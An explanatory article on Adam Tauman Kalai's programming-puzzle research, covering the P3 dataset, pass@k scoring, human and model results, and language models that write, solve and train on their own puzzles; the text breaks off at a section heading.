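# Adam Tauman Kalai's work on programming puzzles and language models that teach themselves to code

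## What a programming puzzle is

A programming puzzle is a coding problem stated entirely as a short program, often a few lines of Python, that takes a proposed answer and returns True or False. The task is to find an answer that makes the program return True. The puzzle needs no English description, worked examples or answer key. *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the format, along with an open dataset of puzzles, as a way to measure how well people and AI systems program. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022), Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai had language models write their own puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that passed the check.

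The two papers share one author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist who worked at Microsoft Research New England from its founding in 2008 until 2023. According to his home page, he now researches safe and ethical AI at OpenAI. His co-authors on the 2021 paper were Tal Schuster of MIT, Ashwin Kalyan of the Allen Institute for AI and Oleksandr Polozov of Microsoft Research. His co-authors on the 2022 paper were Patrick Haluptzok of Microsoft Research and Maddy Bowers of MIT.

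### Language models that write code, and how to score them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Running it repeatedly produces new text one piece at a time, and if the training text contained enough code, the new text can be a working program. Each piece is chosen partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different programs.

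Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a chosen dataset. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) produced OpenAI's code model Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, as described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. A few-shot prompt puts several examples before the problem and doesn't change the model. Schuster and colleagues prompted Codex with five easy puzzles, each followed by its solution, then the unsolved puzzle and the first line of a function for the model to complete.

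How good a model looks depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems, and it solved 28.8% of them with a single attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, a success on any of them counting, the figure was 70.2%. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. One could draw exactly k samples and see whether any passes, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

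$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain only failures. Subtracting the fraction from 1 gives the share of picks with at least one success.

If 2 of 256 samples for a puzzle are correct (Haluptzok and colleagues drew 256 per test puzzle), pass@1 is 1 − 254/256, or 0.8%. For k = 100 the fraction simplifies to (156 × 155)/(256 × 255), about 0.37, so pass@100 is 63%. A model can thus have a fairly high pass@100 even when more than 99% of its samples fail. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler estimate, which treats 2/256 as the true success rate, is biased and on average too low. Here it gives 1 − (1 − 2/256)^100, or 54%. Their own formula, which gives the 63%, is still the standard one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents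 it unchanged.

### The definition, and three examples

Formally a puzzle is a pair (f, x), where f is the verifier and x an input. An answer y is valid if f(y, x) returns True within a time limit t. A solution is a program g that computes the answer from the input, so the condition for success is

$$f(g(x), x) = \text{True}$$

The solver receives the source code of f together with x, and has to produce g.

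Asking for a program is often more convenient than asking for the answer itself. If the puzzle is to find a string one million characters long, the solution `'a' * x` is far shorter than its output. Many puzzles share one verifier and differ only in the input x. Schuster and colleagues call the shared template a problem, so they count their dataset in problems rather than puzzles. Each verifier also declares the type of answer it expects, and the judging code enforces that type because Python does not. For example, one puzzle is to find a string that contains the letter "o" 1,000 times and never "oo". Without the type check, a list of 1,000 "o" strings would be accepted, because it makes the verifier f return True.

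The 2021 paper opens with three puzzles of very different difficulty. The easiest reads:

```
def f1(y: str):
    return y[::-1] + "world" == "Hello world"
```

In Python, `y[::-1]` is y reversed. Reversing y must give "Hello" followed by a space, so y is " olleH". Schuster and colleagues point out that a solution can have Python compute this string by returning `"Hello "[::-1]`.

Another puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. Eight disks of different sizes stand on tower 1, and the player must move them all to tower 3, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. An answer is a list of moves [i, j], each of which takes the top disk of tower i to tower j. The verifier f tracks the disks and checks that each move is legal, but contains no strategy for solving the puzzle. It keeps a list of which tower each disk is on, ordered from the smallest disk to the largest, so the first place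 where i occurs in the list gives the top disk of tower i. For each move, f compares that place with the first place where j occurs. If the moving disk is larger than the top disk of tower j, f halts with an error; otherwise it changes the moving disk's entry to j. After the last move, f returns True if all eight entries are 3. A short recursive program solves the puzzle in 255 moves.

Factoring is the hardest of the three. The input n is a particular 60-digit number, the answer is an integer d, and the whole test is `1 < d < n and n % d == 0`, meaning that d divides n and is neither 1 nor n. Checking a candidate takes one division, but finding a correct answer takes a factoring algorithm built on advanced number theory, such as the quadratic sieve.

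### What English problems and examples leave open

Programming contests usually state a problem in English and mark the submitted program by running it on tests that the contestant cannot see. HumanEval works similarly, with a short English description and an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The description can be ambiguous, even though the tests enforce only one reading. Under the rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a team can file a claim of ambiguity, and if the judges agree, they send a clarification to everybody. Tests also cover only some inputs, so a wrong program may pass them all.

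Schuster and colleagues show one such problem next to its puzzle form. The original, from the contest site Codeforces, has a story about a blind mole who types with both hands shifted by one key, a specification of the input and output formats, and an example. The puzzle consists of the row of keyboard characters, a target string, and a one-line test of whether shifting each character of the answer by one key gives the target. The puzzle is shorter partly because it always shifts to the right, while the original can shift in either direction.

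Input-output examples leave a different ambiguity, which Kalai had worked on for years. *A Machine Learning Framework for Programming by Example* (Menon, Tamuz and colleagues, 2013), which Kalai co-wrote, describes a system in which a user gives one example of a text-processing task and the computer searches for a program that does the same to the rest of the data. Infinitely many programs fit any one example, including a constant function that prints the example's output whatever the input, so the system has to guess which program the user meant. Menon and colleagues trained it to weigh clues. For instance, duplicate lines in the input but not in the output suggest a function that removes duplicates. On a task that turned a list of Oscar winners into unique names with counts, the learned weights cut the search from 30 seconds to half a second. The weights make the system faster and more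 often right, but it can still guess wrong.

Christakopoulou and Kalai (2017), in *Glass-Box Program Synthesis*, proposed to remove the guessing. Their example task is to find the most frequent character in a string. A version stated through examples might say that BUBQJ gives B, ZMFXI gives Z, NEJOL gives N, and RVOII gives I. "Return the first letter" fits three of these four pairs, and the intended rule does not explain why ZMFXI gives Z, since no letter in it repeats. They instead give the solver the source code of the scoring program, which scores a character by the number of times it occurs in the string, added up over random test strings. Ties then no longer matter, and the person posing the problem does not have to solve examples first. They called this "glass-box" synthesis, in contrast to black-box access, where a solver can run the scorer but cannot read its code.

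The same paper contains an early form of the self-training idea. Its system generated practice problems at random from a grammar, searched for programs that scored well on them, and fitted a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to the successful programs to guide the next search. After practice on number theory, it found a program for the greatest common divisor in ten minutes, compared with 30 hours or more without learning.

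A programming puzzle is close to a glass-box problem whose score can only be True or False. The 2017 scorer ran a candidate program on many inputs, but a puzzle's verifier checks one answer for one input, so a solution to the puzzle may work only for that input.

A puzzle leaves no doubt about whether an answer counts, but its function f may not express what the puzzle's author intended. Schuster and colleagues note that such a mistake either makes the puzzle unsolvable or allows an unexpected answer, often a trivial one. Neither outcome worries them much, because every solver faces the same f and the comparison stays fair. This is a good defence of a benchmark but a weaker one of training data, because a model would learn from the trivial answer.

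Having the verifier also changes the meaning of pass@k. Chen and colleagues observe that the metric amounts to letting an oracle that knows the unit tests choose the best of k programs. A programmer given a task in English has no such oracle, but a puzzle solver can check its own answers by running f. It can try 100 solutions, keep whichever passes, and achieve the pass@100 score in practice. It can also use its correct solutions to help solve the remaining puzzles, which Schuster and colleagues call bootstrapping.

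### Why puzzles are NP-complete, and what that leaves out

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the question's length. For puzzles, the question is whether, given f, x and t, there is any y for which f outputs True within t steps. This question is in NP because a valid y is the proof, and checking it means running f for at most t steps.

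This argument depends on the time limit. Without it, f might run forever, and no general method can tell whether a program will halt, so the question would fall outside NP. The definition gives t in unary, as a row of t marks, which keeps the checking time in proportion to the length of the question. If t were written in ordinary digits, thirty of them could stand for more steps than any computer could run. The limit also helps in practice. One puzzle in the dataset is to find a string of code that evaluates to itself, and a bad candidate can send the interpreter into an endless loop.

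NP-complete also means that every other problem in NP can be translated into a puzzle. By definition, any NP problem has a program that checks a proposed proof in polynomial time. Using that program as f and its running time as t gives a puzzle. The translation can be direct, as with Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The clause "x0 or not x7 or x17" becomes `x[0] or not x[7] or x[17]`, and the puzzle is about as long as the formula.

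This establishes that the format is expressive. It says nothing about how hard a given puzzle is, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all puzzles. Schuster and colleagues illustrate the point with the factoring puzzle again, this time with a comment in the source code that gives the factor away. For a solver that reads the source, the puzzle is now trivial. A compiler from Python to SAT would naturally ignore comments, however, and when the team ran a converter on the same n it produced a formula with 113,878 variables and 454,633 terms. The difficulty of a puzzle thus depends on how its author wrote it as well as on what it computes. (As printed, the commented version tests `0 < d` where the original has `1 < d`, so d = 1 passes too. Verifiers are easy to get slightly wrong.)

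### The P3 dataset

Python Programming Puzzles (P3) is the open dataset released with the 2021 paper. Version 0.2 has 397 problems, 386 of them with at least one reference solution. Checking an answer never requires a reference solution. Schuster and colleagues drew on programming contests, the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Wikipedia's lists of logic puzzles, algorithms and unsolved problems. They also drew on Python itself for simple exercises.

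The largest group, 164 problems, is inspired by HumanEval. Codeforces accounts for 47, and 39 are "trivial inverse" problems with very short verifiers. The rest include classic puzzles, number theory, graphs, chess and Conway's Game of Life, and a handful represent famous open problems. The average verifier has 79 syntax tree nodes and the average solution has 84, but for the four ICPC problems the averages are 304 and 569.

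Many tasks need reworking before they fit this format. "Find the shortest path" is an optimization problem, and a verifier cannot easily confirm that no shorter path exists. The team therefore solved such problems themselves, put a bound into x, and asked for a path that meets it. The solver does not see the code that produced the bound. Counting problems become listing problems, because a verifier could check a count only against a stored answer. The puzzle about perfect squares that use all ten digits, for example, requires the full list of 174. Full prime factorization becomes finding any one factor, which a program can repeat to find the rest. For some games the answer is an entire strategy, such as a winning decision tree for Mastermind, and for nim it is a series of moves that beats a given computer opponent.

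An automatic screen also tries trivial answers, such as small integers and common strings, on each new puzzle. It would catch a slip like the one with d = 1, but not an unintended answer that nobody thought to include.

Schuster and colleagues left out several kinds of challenge, including interactive tasks. Translation tasks, in which the programmer turns steps described in words into code, do not make good puzzles, and neither do problems that depend on outside theory, such as finding the probability of rolling a total of 350 with 100 dice. Questions about common sense, names, dates or the content of images have no short program that can check the answer. Much everyday programming is translation from someone's description, so a high score on P3 is evidence about algorithmic reasoning more than about everything a programmer does. Schuster and colleagues wanted puzzles to isolate that reasoning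 and left language understanding to other datasets.

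## How well machines and people solve the puzzles

Schuster and colleagues tested two kinds of solver on P3. One builds candidate programs from a grammar and tests them in order of likelihood, and the other uses a language model to write the program as text. The language models were Codex and GPT-3, the general-purpose OpenAI model on which Codex is based. The scores date from 2021, and today's models are far stronger.

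### Searching through programs

Python represents a program as a syntax tree. For `'1' * s`, the top node is the multiplication, and the string '1' and the variable s hang beneath it. The search solvers fill in such a tree from the top down. At each empty node they consider every grammar rule of the right type. A model gives each rule r a probability that depends on the puzzle f, the rule p at the parent node, and the position i among the parent's children. The likelihood of a whole program g is the product over its nodes:

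$$P(g \mid f) = \prod_{r \in g} P(r \mid f, p, i)$$

Each extra node multiplies a program's probability by a number below 1, so the solver tends to try shorter programs first. It tries programs in order until one makes f return True or it reaches the limit on tries. Special copy rules let it reuse a constant or variable from the puzzle in one step.

Three models supplied the probabilities. The uniform model gives every rule the same probability, apart from a fixed bonus for copying, so using it amounts to a brute-force search that tries the shortest programs first. The random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, uses how often each rule occurs in the puzzle but not the order of the rules. The Transformer, a neural network of the type behind GPT-3, was pretrained on Python code from GitHub and takes the puzzle's code itself as input.

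The programs the solvers found can be simpler than the human ones. One puzzle asks for a string of digits that add up to 679. The reference solution uses 75 nines and a 4, while the random forest and the Transformer both used 679 ones, with a program that works for any total. On a puzzle about where two lines cross, however, both returned the fixed answer [2022, 1], which is right only for those two lines, while the reference solution computes it from the lines' coefficients.

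To test whether the solvers' success depended on the particular numbers in a puzzle, Schuster and colleagues generated 700 new instances of 35 problems that both had solved. With 10,000 tries per instance, the Transformer solved 79%, the random forest 75% and the uniform model 62%. The solvers searched afresh for each instance, so different programs may have solved different instances of the same problem.

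### Sampling from a language model

A language model writes Python directly, without using the tree. Schuster and colleagues compared four prompts. The short prompt contains only the unsolved puzzle and the start of a line for the model to complete. The medium prompt puts five solved tutorial puzzles first, and the long prompt adds English descriptions. The bootstrapping prompt uses only puzzles the model has already solved itself as examples.

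They ran the resulting code in a sandbox with a limit of one second per attempt. Some programs would have used up the machine's memory, and a few contained potentially dangerous system commands, though they found no malicious use in a cursory inspection.

### Bootstrapping without an answer key

Bootstrapping needs no reference solutions because f checks every attempt. The search solvers' grammar covered 138 of the 200 problems in the dataset's first version. The uniform model made 10,000 tries at each of these and solved 38. From the 2,475 uses of grammar rules in those solutions, the random forest and the Transformer learned which rule tends to follow which parent in which kind of puzzle. The trained models then searched again, and their new solutions were added to the training data. After six such cycles, a final round allowed up to a million tries per problem. The random forest ended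 with 68 problems solved and the Transformer with 76, which is 28% and 43% more than the roughly 53 that the uniform model solved with the same number of tries.

The language models' weights never changed. In bootstrapping, the prompt started with no examples, and each correct solution was added to the prompt for the remaining puzzles. Once the solved puzzles no longer fit, each prompt included a random selection of them.

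Bootstrapping was the best of the four strategies for GPT-3, ahead even of the prompt with English descriptions. Codex gained little from it and did about as well with the long prompt, probably because it had already seen so much Python that a few more short examples taught it nothing new. Codex solved up to 127 of the 138 problems.

The second version of the dataset, with 397 problems, came out in time for a test of two Codex models, the larger called davinci and the smaller cushman. These are their pass@k scores:

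| Model and prompt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cushman, medium | 7.1% | 26.7% | 68.3% |
| davinci, medium | 11.2% | 36.7% | 75.3% |
| cushman, long | 14.9% | 42.4% | 76.5% |
| davinci, long | 18.3% | 48.7% | 79.8% |

English descriptions helped the models for every number of tries (k), although the puzzles are complete without them. With a single try, the smaller model, cushman, did better with descriptions than the larger model, davinci, did without them.

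The 79.8% comes mostly from the easier parts of the dataset. Davinci solved 155 of the 164 problems inspired by HumanEval, almost half of its 317 successes, and 38 of the 39 trivial inverse problems. But it solved only 4 of the 23 classic puzzles, 1 of the 7 games and none of the 3 on Conway's Game of Life. If every domain counts equally, its score falls to 54.8%.

### Twenty-one programmers

Schuster and colleagues also gave 30 puzzles to 21 programmers, with up to six minutes for each. The participants first saw the same five tutorial puzzles as in the medium prompt. They solved 24.6 puzzles on average, and one solved all 30. Experienced programmers did better, as one would hope of a programming test. The ten beginners, with less than three years of Python experience, averaged 22.9 puzzles and 194 seconds per puzzle, while the eleven experienced programmers averaged 26.2 puzzles and 149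 seconds.

Codex with the medium prompt needed about 1,000 tries per puzzle to match the beginners. This result is hard to interpret because tries can't be converted into minutes. A person may discard many ideas in six minutes without typing them in.

It is easier to compare the order of difficulty for people and machines. A puzzle's difficulty was measured as the average share of the six minutes it took people, or the share of the allowed tries it took a solver. The rank correlation between people and Codex was 0.563, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In their slides on the paper, Schuster and colleagues give 0.512 for GPT-3 and 0.443 for the Transformer search. Puzzles that are hard for people therefore tend to be hard for machines, but with many exceptions.

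The study was small, and all participants were unpaid volunteers from one large software company. Several felt that six minutes was too short. The puzzles were also easy by P3's standards. Their reference solutions average 21 syntax tree nodes, compared with 84 for the whole dataset. The results are weak evidence of how people would do on the harder problems.

### Memory, reasoning and leaked solutions

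A verifier confirms that an answer is right but not how the solver found it, which matters for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. About 0.03% of Codex's samples solved it. The word "Hanoi" does not appear in the puzzle, but Codex's solution included a link to the Wikipedia article on the Tower of Hanoi, with an invented section title at the end. Codex failed to solve the puzzle after Schuster and colleagues renamed the variable `num_disks` to `n` and removed the error message "bigger disk on top", although the task was unchanged.

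They suggest that the association with the Tower of Hanoi had become weaker, which would mean that Codex relied on recognizing a famous puzzle. It was probably not copying outright, because its code only loosely resembles the code on Wikipedia and the puzzle requires the moves in a different form. The failure could also be bad luck, so it is weaker evidence of memory than the link is. If the true success rate had stayed at 0.03%, 10,000 samples would still include no solution about 5% of the time, and 1,000 samples about 74% of the time.

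A more direct worry about newer models is that they may have trained on P3's reference solutions, which are published in its repository. In Microsoft Research's *AI self-play for algorithm design* (2023), Kalai and Haluptzok warned that solutions might already have leaked into AI training sets. With help from champion competitive programmers, they had assembled a secret test set for uncontaminated evaluation. Nobody knows how far leakage has raised P3 scores. If a model did much better on P3 than on equally hard secret puzzles, that would be a sign of leakage.

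*Meta-Prompting* (2024), which Kalai wrote with Mirac Suzgun, reports a later P3 result. In their method, a controlling model hands parts of a task to "experts" that it defines itself. Its success rate on P3 was 32.7%, which rose to 45.8% when one of the experts could write and run Python. Leaked solutions could have raised both figures, so the 13-point gain is more informative than either score. P3 is no longer a reliable measure of a current model's absolute ability. The Token Games, a newer benchmark covered in a later section, avoids leaked solutions by having models write new puzzles for each other.

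### The open problems in the dataset

Leakage can't help with a puzzle that nobody has solved, and P3 contains several. Schuster and colleagues wrote that if AI surpassed human-level performance on the dataset, breakthroughs on major open problems would follow. This is true only if "human level" means everything people have ever solved. A solver that had finished the 386 problems with reference solutions would then have to solve some of the other eleven, which include famous ones. The average score of the 21 programmers in the study is a much lower standard, and Davinci slightly exceeded it without any such breakthrough, solving 25 of the 30 study puzzles with the long prompt and up to 1,000 tries.

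Solving a puzzle can also be much easier than solving the open problem behind it. A factoring puzzle gives one number to factor, while the open problem is to find an algorithm that factors every number efficiently. The 60-digit number in the 2021 paper's opening example is (2^89 − 1) × (2^107 − 1). A loop that tries 2^k − 1 for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on finds a factor after 88 divisions, but this method doesn't help factor numbers in general.

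P3 also contains a 309-digit number from the RSA Factoring Challenge, a contest with cash prizes that has since ended. As of 2023, nobody had factored it, according to Microsoft Research. The status of the general problem has since become less certain. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes in the statement and are not publishing their methods. Two days earlier, Tangermann (2026) noted in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that no AI company had publicly announced an algorithm that cracks RSA. Based on the public record, factoring large numbers is therefore still an open problem.

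**Collatz cycles.** The Collatz process halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. The puzzle is to find a cycle that never reaches 1, which would disprove the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the puzzle has no answer, and a proof of the conjecture would earn no points on P3. A September 2026 manuscript by Lech Mazur on the AI mathematics site ProofAtlas proves that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, or about 144 steps for a million. A cycle could still exist among the remaining numbers, and ProofAtlas lists the full conjecture as open.

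**Conway's 99-vertex graph.** The mathematician John Conway offered $1,000 for settling whether there is a graph with 99 vertices in which any two joined vertices have exactly one common neighbour and any two unjoined vertices have exactly two. The verifier is two lines long and checks only 4,851 pairs of vertices. As with Collatz, one valid answer would settle the question, while a proof that no such graph exists would show that the puzzle has no solution. The question appears to be still open.

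In the graph isomorphism puzzle, the solver gets two graphs that are the same except for the labels on their vertices, and must match the vertices. In 2021 the best general algorithm was László Babai's, which runs in quasi-polynomial time, slightly slower than polynomial. No polynomial-time algorithm appears to have been found since.

**Planted clique and parity with noise.** In the planted clique problem, someone picks some vertices in a random graph and joins them all to each other, and the solver has to find those vertices. In learning parity with noise, each example is a row of n bits with a label showing whether the bits in a hidden set of positions add up to an odd number. Some labels are wrong, and the solver has to find the hidden set. The fastest algorithm known in 2021, which Kalai invented with Avrim Blum and Hal Wasserman, takes roughly 2^(n/log n) steps. Both problems were open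 in 2021, but they may have been solved since, given the many AI results of 2026. Anthropic's November 2026 work on lattice encryption, which rests on related problems with noisy data, settles neither. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes the work as a theoretical quantum attack that weakens the mathematics only slightly.

AI has meanwhile solved many other open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits that result to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models. Few of these results look like answers to a puzzle. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement.

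Colouring the plane illustrates the difference. The question is how many colours are needed to colour every point so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough by finding a graph with 1,581 vertices. Gasarch (2026) writes in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that when he heard OpenAI had ruled out five colours as well, he assumed it had searched cleverly for a larger graph. The proof instead shows that any colouring with five colours would imply a better-behaved one, and that no such better-behaved colouring can exist.

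The puzzle format could accommodate mathematical proofs. A verifier could run a proof checker such as Lean and accept a proof up to some maximum length. In the P3 puzzles on open problems, the answer is instead a factor, a cycle or a graph.

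## How a model trains on puzzles it wrote itself

In the 2021 experiments, bootstrapping was limited to the puzzles in P3 because people had to write every puzzle. Haluptzok and colleagues had the language model write puzzles too. It can write a puzzle without having a solution, because a puzzle needs only a verifier.

### One round of the loop

A round starts with a prompt made of puzzles sampled at random from P3's training set, without solutions. The team included as many as the model could read at once, a median of 43 for Codex. Every function in the prompt is named f, and the prompt ends with `def f(`, so the most likely continuation is another puzzle. Some of the puzzles Codex wrote are plain arithmetic, such as finding c so that `c + 50000 == 174653`. Others take some thought, such as finding a string that reads the same in both directions and contains "Hello", "there" and "you!" exactly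 4,600 times each. Codex solved that one by writing out all the copies, then appending the whole string in reverse.

A filter then removes duplicates (fewer than 1%), code that Python cannot parse, and puzzles that don't declare a valid answer type. As with P3's own puzzles, it also removes puzzles that a trivial answer solves. The trivial answers here are the integers from −10 to 100, eight short strings such as "cat" and "foo", and lists of up to three items from a small set. Every puzzle with a True-or-False answer counts as trivial too, because a solver can try both. The filter removes about half of the generated puzzles.

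The model makes 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, using the 2021 prompt with five solved tutorial puzzles. The interpreter runs the verifier on each attempt for at most one second. If more than eight distinct solutions pass, the team keeps the eight shortest. They then fine-tune the model on one long text in which each solution follows its puzzle. The fine-tuned model can write and solve the next batch.

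The GPT-Neo models, described below, went through two rounds. The first produced 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs per model, and the second produced a million. The first round was partly a way to save time, since a fine-tuned model generates verified pairs much faster. The million pairs include fewer than a million distinct puzzles because a puzzle can have several solutions. At eight solutions each, 125,000 puzzles would yield a million pairs, though solving them would still take 16 million attempts.

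Apart from the human writing in the models' pretraining data, people supplied only the 155 training puzzles and the five worked examples. Nobody had to judge whether a new puzzle was interesting. Kalai and Haluptzok explain in their Microsoft Research post that they wanted useful puzzles instead, and measured usefulness by whether training on the puzzles improved the model's score on a held-out test.

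### Easy puzzles fill the dataset

The rule for keeping solutions also skews the training data toward easier puzzles. If a model succeeds in half of its 128 attempts at a puzzle, it produces 64 correct solutions, and the puzzle supplies eight training pairs as long as at least eight of those solutions differ. A puzzle that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has only a 12% chance of being solved in 128 attempts, and a success usually yields a single pair. On average, the easier puzzle contributes about 60 times as much training data.

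Preferring short solutions can favor ones that teach the model less. For the arithmetic puzzle above, it favors `return 124653` over longer code that does the subtraction.

The bias towards easy problems also appears in mathematics. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a synthetic dataset built by sampling answers to the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and keeping the correct ones. The hardest of the five difficulty levels was the largest in the original collection, but more than half of its problems were missing from the synthetic set, and it supplied only 10.5% of the samples. With enough attempts, the models in the study found correct answers to more than 99% of a set of MATH test problems, so spending more attempts on hard problems would recover many of them. This remedy is less certain for self-written puzzles, because a puzzle still unsolved after 128 attempts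 may be hard or may have no answer.

### Self-improvement and learning from a stronger model

Haluptzok and colleagues built four datasets of a million verified pairs each, one from Codex and one from each of three GPT-Neo models. The GPT-Neo models are open models from the research group EleutherAI, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team trained all three on all four datasets. They couldn't train Codex because OpenAI's API didn't allow it.

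The test consisted of 228 P3 puzzles that the team had held out of training, 150 of them derived from HumanEval. These are the results for the largest GPT-Neo model after one pass through each dataset:

| Training data | Pairs | Tokens (pieces of text) | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7.5% |
| Codex's solutions to human puzzles | 635 | 74,000 | 10.5% |
| Verified, from the 125-million model | 1 million | 74 million | 15.4% |
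| Verified, from the 1.3-billion model | 1 million | 65 million | 18.9% |
| Verified, from the 2.7-billion model itself | 1 million | 66 million | 20.6% |
| Unverified, from Codex | 1 million | 113 million | 21.5% |
| Verified, from Codex | 1 million | 98 million | 38.2% |

The evidence for self-improvement is the rise from 7.5% to 20.6%, or from about 17 solved puzzles to about 47. The two smaller models also at least doubled their pass rates when they trained on their own data. The 38.2% came instead from knowledge distillation, in which the 2.7-billion-parameter model learned from the output of Codex, a much stronger model. That result doesn't show whether Codex could have improved by training on its own puzzles. The larger Codex model, davinci, still scored higher than every GPT-Neo model that trained on Codex's data.

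Training on the 125-million-parameter model's puzzles and solutions doubled the larger model's score to 15.4%. This is surprising because the smaller model is about a twentieth of the size and is unlikely to have contained much programming knowledge that the larger one lacked. Much of the gain in all these runs may therefore come from practice at the task itself, which is to read a verifier and return an answer of the right type. But even after 11 passes through the Codex data, more than a billion tokens in total, the models still did better with the five solved tutorial puzzles in the prompt.

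The comparison with human puzzles is weaker than it looks in the table. The 635 solutions cover only 95 of the 155 training puzzles, and the model's own dataset contains about 900 times as much text. (The first version of the paper gave 7.5% for this run, no better than without training.) So the result does not show that training on new puzzles is better than training on more solutions to the old ones. Testing that would require sampling enough solutions to the human puzzles to train on a dataset of comparable size.

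The gains were fairly even across types of puzzle. One fine-tuned model's overall score rose about fivefold, as did its score on the HumanEval puzzles, which account for about 70% of its total. P3 has only 164 HumanEval puzzles, so at most 14 of them can have been among the 155 training puzzles. This makes it less likely that the model merely practised near-copies of the test. The 11 classic puzzles remained hard, and the fine-tuned model's score on them was still below the untrained model's average for the whole test.

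### What the filter contributes

The two Codex datasets were meant to separate what a model learns from Codex from what it learns through the interpreter. The team did not check Codex's solutions in the unverified set. Training on that set raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's score from 7.5% to 21.5%, and training on the verified set raised it to 38.2%. In a preliminary workshop version, *Generating Programming Puzzles to Train Language Models*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai had already concluded that knowledge comes from both the interpreter and the generating model. They left repeated self-improvement to future work.

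The two datasets differ in their puzzles as well as their solutions, so the 16.7-point gap doesn't measure the effect of correct solutions alone. The filter also removes every puzzle that Codex failed to solve, and these tend to be longer and harder. The unverified solutions are also longer on average, which partly explains why the unverified set has 15% more text for the same number of pairs.

This could bias the comparison in either direction. Some of the removed puzzles were probably broken or impossible, and a model gains little from those. Others were hard but sound, and losing them may have hurt. Later work suggests that this loss can be large. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on contest solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model that writes out its reasoning first. They trained one version on 151,251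 solutions that passed the tests and another on the same number that failed. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, the first scored 47.0% and the second 52.3%. When they looked for the reason, they found that the incorrect solutions belonged to harder problems.

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) also reports that stricter checking removes a disproportionate share of hard problems. Models trained on a mix with 40% hard problems and 20% easy ones scored an average of 6 points higher on pass@1 than models trained on the reverse. A model wrote the tests in that study, so some rejected programs were correct. A puzzle's verifier rejects a correct program only when the program exceeds the time limit.

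This doesn't show that wrong solutions are good training data for puzzles. A failed attempt by DeepSeek-R1 includes pages of reasoning, much of which may be sound, while one by Codex is just a short program that returns a wrong answer. A cleaner experiment would keep the puzzles fixed and compare training on correct solutions with training on incorrect ones. Codex must have produced both kinds for many puzzles in its 128 attempts at each. Until someone runs that experiment, the safest reading is that filtering as a whole helped a great deal and that correctness probably accounts for much of the improvement.

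### How varied the puzzles are

A model could satisfy the filter by writing the same kind of puzzle over and over. To measure variety, Haluptzok and colleagues turned each puzzle into a list of 2,048 numbers with a Codex tool that gives similar code similar numbers. They sorted the 397 P3 puzzles into clusters on this basis, then took 10,000 puzzles from each synthetic dataset and assigned each one to the nearest cluster. If p_i is the share of puzzles in cluster i, and C is the number of clusters, the diversity of the dataset is its entropy:

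$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Entropy is 0 if all puzzles fall into one cluster and reaches its maximum, 3 bits for eight clusters, if they spread evenly. P3 scores 2.85, Codex's puzzles 2.69, and the GPT-Neo models' puzzles 2.60, 2.45 and 2.28, from the largest model to the smallest. In the smallest GPT-Neo model's sample, 40% of the puzzles fall into a single cluster, compared with 29% in the largest cluster of Codex's puzzles.

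The datasets rank in the same order by diversity as by training results, but diversity can't explain much of the difference between the best two. Codex's puzzles are only 0.09 bits more diverse than the 2.7-billion model's, yet training on them nearly doubled the score. The measure doesn't capture entirely new kinds of puzzle, because its clusters come from P3 and each puzzle is assigned to the nearest one. It also doesn't test whether a puzzle makes sense. One cluster is centred on matching brackets, and the smallest model's puzzles closest to its centre are mostly jumbles of string counts.

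The team used the same lists of numbers to check how closely the models' puzzles copied the training puzzles. The Codex puzzle closest to a training puzzle was a postage stamp problem in which only the list of available stamps had changed. Only 0.3% of the Codex puzzles were about that close or moderately further away. The smallest model's puzzles were closest to the training puzzles.

Codex may also have drawn on its training data. One of its puzzles requires a discrete logarithm, which means finding how many times to multiply by a fixed number, keeping only the remainder after a division each time, to reach a target. The team traced the problem to a 2015 challenge on the site Advent of Code, although they could not find the same code anywhere. P3 also has a discrete logarithm puzzle, but it is in the test set, so the idea can't have come from the prompt.

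### Why the second round added little

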